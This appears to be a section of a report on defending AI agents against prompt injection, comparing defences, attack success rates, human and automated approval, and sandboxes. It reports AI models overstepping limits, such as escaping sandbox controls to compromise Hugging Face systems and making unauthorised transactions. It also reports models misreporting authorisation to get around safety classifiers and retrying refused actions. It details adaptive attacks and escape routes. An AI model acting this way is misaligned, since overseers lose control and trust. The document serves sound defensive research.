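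FIDES's perfect security score is weaker evidence than it looks. Costa and colleagues labelled a kind of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which guaranteed that the labels were right. A company would have to assign labels before it knew where an attack would come from. The tests also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed it, so they don't show how safe that form of endorsement is.

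Twin Agent completed more office, travel and banking tasks than the undefended assistant, but its score on Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. Hu and colleagues also tested it on SWE-bench, a set of real programming faults, with attacks planted in the fault reports. With GPT-5.2, the undefended assistant fixed 61.2% of the faults and carried out 97% of the attacks. When the researchers separated the two agents completely, with no hints, the attacks stopped but the assistant fixed nothing. With hints of up to 100 characters, it fixed 62.5% of the faults and carried out none of the attacks, at about twice the cost.

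### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in these benchmarks were fixed before the defences existed, but a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it. Hu and colleagues tested this kind of attack on SWE-bench. They optimised malicious hints against the Safe Agent, then planted text telling the Explore Agent to pass them on, which it did every time. The filter let at least one hint through in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 tasks (4.7% of the total).

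When the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded. They conclude that the earlier successes were largely due to chance, but an attacker who can keep sending emails to a company could still succeed eventually. In a separate test, raising the limit on hints from 50 to 200 characters made the assistant more useful and also made attacks more likely to succeed.

Narisetty and colleagues argue that research on defences outside the model, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, has the same gap. Developers of filters and specially trained models had also reported near-perfect scores on fixed tests before adaptive attacks broke most of those defences. Shi and colleagues had tried adaptive attacks on Progent, but no one had applied a common, independent test to all these systems.

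In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both ran the assistant and wrote its policies. Like CaMeL, Progent relies on ordinary code to check each action, though it isn't a two-model design. They used eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo, paired them with every planted attack, and repeated the study three times. The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine, already approved step, in the hope that the policy-writing model would permit it.

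| Tasks | Attacks succeeded: no defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

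Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, though that may be because the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the planted text sound routine also made the assistant less likely to act on it. They tried only one adaptive attack, and did not test one that used only permitted actions or one optimised by computer with access to the model's internals.

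The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the small model ignored the planted text even without a defence. In one example, it read an instruction hidden in a calendar entry, ignored it, and answered the user's question about her appointments. The researchers suggest that a model asked only to read and summarise is harder to divert than one that is already sending money or posting messages.

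Progent more than halved the share of Slack tasks completed, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security products on this approach, but they describe their study as one preliminary result on a weak model.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof could in principle cover attacks that nobody has tried. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) gives precise definitions of a leak and proves which of 25 small example systems are secure. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified all of them.

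Dongol first had to define what counts as a leak. A rule that outsiders may learn nothing would forbid an assistant to send its user's free times to someone who asks for a meeting. He therefore compares the real assistant with an imaginary *reference* assistant that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. If *D* is the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending some input, the assistant is *relatively secure* when

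*D(real) ⊆ D(reference)*

If planted text makes the assistant send out the user's calendar, the assistant still counts as secure as long as anyone could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting, because the attacker has gained nothing. It counts as insecure if the text makes it send a password reset code, since no honest request would have produced the code.

The definition can be too permissive. For example, an assistant might tell outsiders whether they have guessed a secret number correctly. For any two numbers, some guess distinguishes them, so the assistant counts as relatively secure even if an attack reveals the whole number. Dongol gives a stricter definition that avoids this problem.

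His main result, the *fence theorem*, concerns a monitor that withdraws tools when the assistant first reads untrusted content. If the monitor withdraws every tool that planted text could make the model call, and never gives them back, the assistant is secure under both definitions, whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that:

- ordinary code runs a plan fixed in advance, and every tool call and every read goes through the monitor;
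- each piece of planted text causes a single tool call;
- the model doesn't decide when to obey by looking at secrets or at the monitor's answers;
- the attacker sees the content and order of outgoing messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.

It excludes assistants whose model chooses each action as it goes, which is how the accounts assistant works. It also excludes wrong plans, groups of assistants, and tools such as search engines, whose replies depend on what the assistant sends them. Above all, it covers only leaks, so it excludes an attack that redirects a payment without revealing anything.

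Several of the verdicts concern the designs in this section:

| Design | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The monitor withdraws tools before the first untrusted read | Secure |
| The monitor withdraws them after that read | Leaks |
| Two models without labels | Leaks, because the quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply |
| Two models with labels like CaMeL's | Secure, but the monitor also refuses the honest reply |
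| The same, with a plan that sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks, because the choice reveals part of the notes |
| The user approves the next message, whatever it says | Leaks |
| The user approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can see its timing |

The labelled two-model system is secure only because it never sends a reply. The quarantined model had both the private notes and the outsider's email, so the system labelled its reply private, even though a legitimate reply would have used only the email. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values according to the decisions behind them. This is meant to stop the leak through "1" or "0", but Dongol did not model that mode.

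A proof of security also doesn't show that a system is useful. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every request passes his test. In the accounts office, the fence would remove the assistant's power to send email as soon as it opened the first message, so it couldn't answer any supplier after reading her query. A new session with an empty context can safely restore that power, but only until the assistant opens the next message.

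Dongol also modelled the ChatGPT memory flaw, in which planted text made the app send later conversations to an attacker. A fence that restores tools in each new session fails if the app loads the attacker's text from memory and treats it as trusted. The proof holds again if the fence treats memory as untrusted.

### False data and necessary instructions

Untrusted text can still introduce false information even if the planner never reads it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan fixes the action and the recipient, but text planted in a calendar entry can still change what the email says. If the user is replying to the attacker, the quarantined model might also hide confidential information in the reply.

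In the accounts office, separating the models wouldn't stop Anna from invoicing for goods that never arrived, because the plan, the account number and the amount would all be right. Separation also wouldn't help when the assistant only produces text for the clerk. Costa and colleagues note that planted text could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and their rules don't treat answers to the user as important actions.

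Hiding text can also lead to bad decisions without any attack. One AgentDojo task tells the assistant to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because outsiders could have written them. The model saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description. This broke no rule, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

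Other tasks, including many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of these banking tasks, as its designers intended, because it can't distinguish the instructions in a bill that the user meant the assistant to follow from those an attacker added.

How often this happens depends on the work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant should very rarely need untrusted text to determine its actions. In AgentDojo, only 5% of office tasks depend on what the assistant finds, which supports their view, but about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks do. The accounts clerk's request to "deal with the replies" resembles the banking tasks, because each supplier's email determines what the assistant should do next.

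A fixed list of permitted responses would help with some of these emails. The quarantined model could classify each one as an invoice, a request for a copy or a change of address, and the planning model could follow a set procedure for each type. An attacker could then choose only among those procedures. For anything else, CaMeL and similar systems ask the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues call these tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a general account of which ones can be made secure.

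### Use in products

Google Chrome partly applies this separation by keeping unfiltered web pages away from the User Alignment Critic, which reviews proposed actions. The Dual LLM pattern instead keeps untrusted text away from the planner.

Full separation is harder to add to an existing assistant than a check on tool calls. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a company would have to rewrite its assistant to use CaMeL or adopt a new planner to use FIDES, whereas Progent can check tool calls without changes to the assistant. They mention a deployed version of FIDES but don't name a product that contains it. That version treats unlabeled data as trusted. If a developer connected a new supplier mailbox and forgot to label it, the planning model would read strangers' emails as trusted data.

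## Can resistant models or approval of each action replace hard limits?

Each limit on an assistant makes it somewhat less useful to the employee, and companies accept this because planted text can take over the model. If models almost never followed instructions in planted text, or if someone reliably checked each action before it took effect, the accounts assistant could keep most of the clerk's access.

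### How resistant the newest models are

In 2025, determined attackers could get past any leading model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which people sent 1.8 million prompt injections to agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 worked. The organisers then built a benchmark from the results, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested.

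Models have become much more resistant since then. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, run by the security firm Gray Swan, roughly 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports a success rate of 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

Gray Swan has since built a harder benchmark with government institutes in the UK and US. It draws on newer contests like the one described in *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026), where 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded against all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against that model and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a nearly identical set of attacks.

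OpenAI also runs its own tests, in which another model writes the attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed by a user and 3.77% of those hidden in emails, web pages and other content. OpenAI reports that Astra failed on 0.21% of the hidden attacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next Fable model in November.

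### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic makes its boldest claim about *auto mode*, a setting in Claude Code that replaces most requests for the user's permission with an automatic check. The check uses detectors called *probes* to scan incoming content for planted instructions, and a classifier to examine each action before it runs. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that when the company published its results in August 2026, one of its staff said the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

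The results come from a test that Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run in July. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these rates:

| Product and setting | Model | Successful attempts |
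|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, no permission checks | Latest Claude models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, automatic review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The second row shows that this test provides little evidence about how well auto mode works. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the automatic check had hardly anything left to stop.

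Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not in the table, so the test measures how well those attacks carry over to other models rather than what an attacker could achieve by working directly on Opus 5. The testers also used their own connection to the browser, without the extra safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published.

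The number of scenarios matters more than the 720 attempts if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. No attack succeeded in any of the 72 scenarios, but that could still happen if about 4% of such scenarios were vulnerable.

### What repetition does to a low rate

An attacker who can email the accounts department can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

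*P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With one attack every working day for a year (*n* = 250), it is 22%.

The reported figure for Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts is lower than the 9.5% the formula predicts, even though the attacker could adapt. Rounding might explain the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would give about 5.4%. But the formula also overestimates the rate for other models. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last three rows use Gray Swan's newer benchmark.

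| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The formula fails because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1%. If every task has that rate, 100 attempts on a task will succeed at least once 63% of the time. But if one task in ten has a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero, 100 attempts per task will succeed at least once on only about 10% of tasks.

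Gray Swan attacked Opus 5 as it operated a computer through the screen, and five of 2,800 attempts succeeded. According to Anthropic's figures, all five were in one of the 14 scenarios tested. If the successes had been spread at random, all five would land in a single scenario in only about one in 38,000 tests. A low average success rate is therefore little reassurance to a company that doesn't know whether its own invoice processing is unusually vulnerable.

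However, an attacker can learn from failed attempts and adapt. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), and adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

Those defences are now old, but a test of current models on programming tasks had a similar result. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 without probes, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. This attacker had a 90.93% success rate against the same model and broke all 40 scenarios.

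Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than a real attack, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used for scoring. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts may give them away. But an attacker can buy access to the same commercial model, rehearse in private, and then send the email that works to a thousand companies. Those companies may all use the same model, so an email that fools one assistant is more likely to fool the others.

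### One model, seven success rates

Published rates for a single model vary so much that none of them can serve as the probability of a break-in. These are the figures for Opus 5:

| Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, with auto mode | 0% |
| Gray Swan's attacker, operating a computer | 0.18% |
| Gray Swan's newer benchmark, one attempt | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's browser tasks, no safeguards | 2.09% |
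| Gray Swan's attacker, programming | 2.68% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | 10.0% |
| Gray Swan's stronger attacker, programming | 90.93% |

A model's resistance to attack can depend as much on the setting as on the attacker. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a programming test. When it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

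The 10.0% figure comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which is closer to the work of an accounts office than the programming tests are. It adds attacks to long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and checks whether the attacker achieves a goal like stealing data or installing ransomware. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from high success rates, and it advertises the benchmark as the one whose attacks succeed most often against leading models. Even so, the best models resisted most attacks. The success rate was 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 34.9% across the original 21 models and 91.4% against Grok 4.5.

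Other vendors report much higher attack success rates. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), at the software firm StackOne, tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 215 scenarios involving business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. The scenarios left it unclear exactly what the user had authorised. Between 32% and 81% of attacks succeeded when no separate guard protected the model. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) found that all eight models they tested failed in most of 147 workplace scenarios. Both results suggest that ambiguous office work is harder to defend than tasks with a clear boundary, although differences in the attacks could also explain the higher rates.

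A company may not get the model whose score it read. Fable 5.1 has a filter that passes requests that look related to hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Gray Swan's first programming test of Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 supplied 95% of the valid responses, and 9.26% of attacks succeeded overall. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was meant to prevent one kind of misuse, but it made the product easier to hijack. Anthropic is working on how its filters interact.

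### People who approve almost everything

Another possible substitute for hard limits is to have a person approve each action. Claude Code originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and later reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve most requests because most are safe. Other habits are better evidence of how carefully people review. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole job. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and Anthropic says that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

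To measure how carelessly people approve actions, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

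The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one replaced request, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking each person's attention over time. The drop is still consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless.

Human review would have added very little to auto mode in this study. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

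The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because the test environment put neither their own files nor an employer's systems at risk. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that did better. But the gap is so large that these problems would have to be severe to reverse it.

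The study provides less evidence about approvals in an accounts office. A clerk may be unable to judge a technical command, but she would probably notice a request to pay a familiar supplier through an unfamiliar account. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention to a question when it comes up rarely and concerns something they understand. A company could therefore require approval for only a few consequential actions and have ordinary code block or allow the rest.

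### How often the automatic reviewer misses

Auto mode isn't subject to fatigue, but it still makes mistakes. It missed 11% of commands in the tester study, and in an earlier evaluation it missed about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes beyond its instructions with no attacker involved. In a two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting.

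Part of that improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, though it began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode over manual approval, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

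A reviewer's miss matters only if the model has already misbehaved. If the model obeyed 1% of attacks and the reviewer missed 7% of the resulting actions, only 0.07% of attacks would succeed, provided the two failures were independent. They may not be, because the same attacker is working on every layer and can keep the attempts that pass them all. This applies even if an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier separately, as Anthropic argues.

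Adding probes cut the success rate of Gray Swan's stronger attacker against Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still broke all 40 despite the probes. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time.

The model may also try to get around the reviewer. When Codex's automatic review refused an action in an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to circumvent the refusal 5% of the time, usually by retrying something similar. OpenAI saw no such attempts by GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use and found that its newest model at the time worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying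 to finish the user's task, but a reviewer that relies on the model's account of the user's wishes could be misled in the same way during an attack.

### When the user makes the request

A resistant model has to tell the user's wishes apart from everyone else's, so its resistance fails when an attacker persuades the user to pass on the attacker's instructions. This is why Claude Code leaked an employee's login keys in almost every run of Anthropic's phishing exercise. Anthropic comments that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

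A more resistant model would not necessarily have helped, because the model is supposed to obey the user. Anthropic thinks only egress control or keeping the folder with the keys out of Claude's reach would have worked. Auto mode now has a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside the company. That might stop a repeat, but only if the classifier recognises that the action belongs in that category.

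A model that resists planted text can still misjudge an honest request. OpenAI tested its models in imitation workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task could be completed safely. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests. Telling it when to stop and ask the user reduced this to 4.3%, but the rate of data leaks barely changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so these rates would be lower in ordinary office work.

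### An untrusted program or one layer of protection

David C and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advise designers to treat the model as though an attacker might control it. On this view, a drop in the attack success rate from 5% to 0.1% is welcome but doesn't change which permissions are safe to grant. Anthropic counts the model's resistance to attack as one of several layers of defense. It accepts that this layer "can't stand alone", but relies more heavily on the model and auto mode where stronger barriers are unavailable.

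The practical disagreement is over how much extra access a resistant model should get. A rough way to settle it is to estimate the yearly loss:

*expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × damage per success*

Suppose the accounts office receives 250 attacks a year and 0.1% succeed, or one every four years on average. The expected loss is $25 a year if the worst result is a wrongly matched invoice that costs $100 to correct, but $100,000 a year if the assistant can redirect a $400,000 payment.

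A more resistant model lowers the success rate of attacks, while narrower permissions reduce the damage a successful attack can do. The company can know the possible damage in advance because it sets the permissions, but it can't know the success rate, which depends on attacks that nobody has written yet and may change whenever the provider switches models. Hard limits on permissions are therefore the better protection against losses the company couldn't absorb, however good the model's latest test results are.

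Counting a model's resistance as a layer of defense makes more sense when the harm is small or easy to reverse, or when hard limits can't stop the attack. For example, if the company has no delivery records to check, only the model's resistance or an alert clerk can prevent an invoice match for goods that a dishonest supplier never sent.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve every step, but the results made him more interested in running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Both positions are compatible with letting the accounts office's assistant match invoices and draft replies under an automatic check, while ordinary code refuses every change to a supplier's bank details.

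## Do the barriers themselves hold?

Hard limits protect a company only if a hijacked model can't break the software that enforces them. The accounts assistant may write and run a short program to add up a batch of invoices. Planted text may have influenced that program, so a barrier has to keep the program away from the rest of the computer and the company's network.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

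Every program depends on the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, memory and network hardware. To open a file, a program makes a *system call*, a request that the kernel checks and carries out. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and a serious bug in one of them could let a program take over the kernel and with it the whole machine.

A *container* gives a program its own view of files, processes and networks, so it normally can't see anything outside the container. But all the containers on a machine share that machine's kernel, so a kernel bug could let a program escape. Operators usually reduce this risk with seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks system calls the program doesn't need.

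Google's gVisor adds a *user-space kernel*, an ordinary program that runs between the container and the real kernel. It handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel, which prevents code in the container from exploiting many kernel bugs.

A *virtual machine*, such as the one Cowork uses, is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The software that runs it, called a *hypervisor*, uses processor features to keep the virtual machine's memory separate from that of the host, the real computer it runs on. A program inside can take complete control of the virtual machine and still be confined to it.

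| Barrier | What an occupant must defeat to reach the host | Where Anthropic uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox around an ordinary program | The sandbox's rules, or the user's own kernel | Claude Code |
| Container | The shared kernel, or a mistake in the container's settings | – |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, then the real kernel through the few requests gVisor makes | Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers |
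| Virtual machine | The hypervisor or a simulated device, usually after the inner kernel | Claude Cowork |

Stronger barriers add more overhead. A virtual machine must boot a whole operating system, whereas Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay. No barrier protects anything the company deliberately shares across it, such as a folder.

### What held and what failed at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have all been dependable in its products, but that a proxy it wrote itself failed, letting files leave through an approved address. It attributes the standard components' reliability to years of testing by well-resourced attackers before anyone built assistants.

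Claude Code had a similar problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which it processed material from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, an attacker's settings file could make Claude Code run commands at start-up. Anthropic has since changed it to read such settings only after the user has agreed to trust the folder.

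This is one company's account of its own products, and attackers had easier routes than the hypervisor, so the record can't show how well the hypervisor would resist an attacker who had no other way out.

Anthropic also moved parts of Cowork outside the barrier. The first version ran the entire assistant in the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the software that directs the model outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved locally installed connectors to the user's computer, partly because some needed to work with other programs there. Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the assistant minimal, but a company that buys an assistant "in a virtual machine" still needs to know which parts run inside it.

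Exceptions are another weak point. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to sandbox it. Persuasive planted text or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork's original design gave no component the authority to make exceptions.

### Services that act for an isolated program

A barrier can also work correctly but fail to cover every route. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked is now called *complete mediation*. Suppose the accounts assistant's sandbox has no internet connection but can use an internal document converter, and the converter downloads images from the web. A program in the sandbox may then reach the internet by giving the converter a document. If two sandboxed assistants can both save files in the converter's storage, they can exchange messages there. The real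 boundary therefore includes every service the sandbox can call and whatever those services can reach.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In October, Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) reported that the security start-up AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for isolating code, that could let an assistant leak data past its network restrictions.

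Some people conclude from such cases that a capable enough model will always find a weakness in whatever confines it. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the models escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that even today's standard hardened sandbox has flaws that would let a rogue agent escape. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the Vercel flaw, but Vercel did not yet know how to fix it.

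*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues instead that OpenAI's containment was incomplete. OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but the models could still make requests through a shared internal service, so not all of their access was checked. The service also let supposedly separate test runs communicate. Access intended for downloading software packages gave the models a route to the wider internet, far more than the task needed.

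That diagnosis is convincing, but it offers a company limited reassurance, because almost any escape will look like incomplete construction once investigators have found the gap. The company needs to find its gaps beforehand, and OpenAI failed to do so despite having far more expertise than most employers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that building and checking a complete boundary is difficult, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

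In both cases, the weakness was in what the sandbox could contact, and neither account attributes the initial escape to the hypervisor or the kernel. Cutting off the sandbox's access to a service prevents escapes through that service's flaws, including unknown ones. OpenAI is now adding controls meant to keep one compromised program or supporting service from giving access to the internet or to other internal networks.

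The accounts assistant is much less likely to attempt such an escape unprompted than OpenAI's models, which had been given difficult hacking tasks and were running with reduced safeguards. In a later test modelled on the incident, those models became less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. In the largest reduction, the tendency fell by a factor of more than 100. But planted text could give the accounts assistant a goal that it would never have pursued for the clerk.

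### Eleven attacks and the rules they broke

Most known attacks on assistants have not needed to break a sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven attacks by the security principles they violated. Its table lists insecure information flow for all eleven, so the shortened version below gives only the other principles. *Tamper resistance* means that untrusted parts of a system can't alter the trusted ones.

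| Target | Result | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Leaked private data such as emails | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a programming assistant | Made its files accessible from the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, in a separate attack | Leaked secrets | Least privilege |
| Cursor, a code editor | Leaked secrets | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Leaked keys | Least privilege |
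| Assistants that operate a computer | Ran an attacker's commands | Least privilege, human error |
| ChatGPT's Mac app | Leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a programming assistant | Changed its own settings and ran an attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek's chat service | Lost control of a user's account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools built on language models | Gave an attacker control of the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
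| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing assistant | Leaked personal details from a logged-in site | Human error |

The paper's table lists six cases of excessive privilege, and its text counts the ChatGPT flaw as another. The text also says that the Cursor attack violated complete mediation and tamper resistance.

The perfect score for information flow is less informative than it looks. The researchers use the term for both secrets getting out and an assistant accepting instructions from an unknown source. Every prompt injection involves the second, so every case was likely to count. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from Johann Rehberger's work.

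As the paper describes them, none of the eleven attacks required a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor. The assistants leaked data or ran commands using tools and connections they already had. Moving the accounts assistant from a container to a virtual machine without changing its permissions would therefore do little against attacks like these.

### A more capable occupant

Companies live with many weaknesses in their internal systems because outsiders can't easily reach those systems, and finding a way through them has taken skilled people a lot of time. An attacker who hijacks an assistant with access to the internal network can reach them, and recent models are removing the need for that skill and time.

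In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. The network was weakly defended and contained a route the testers had planted.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder network with stronger security controls and no planted route. The institute spent five months on it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

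| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two Astra models went beyond known techniques. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks.

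The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that apply in public use, no security team was watching or responding, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. But the models had no login credentials and no internet access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

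The setup error makes the test less informative about breaking in from outside, but more relevant to a hijacked assistant, which also starts inside the company. The accounts assistant would have one advantage over the tested models, because it works under the clerk's login. A more important difference is that the tested models lacked the safeguards that normally make a commercial model refuse or limit this kind of work. Text planted to hijack a commercial model would have to overcome those safeguards as well. A company running a downloaded model might not have the same protection, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability soon.

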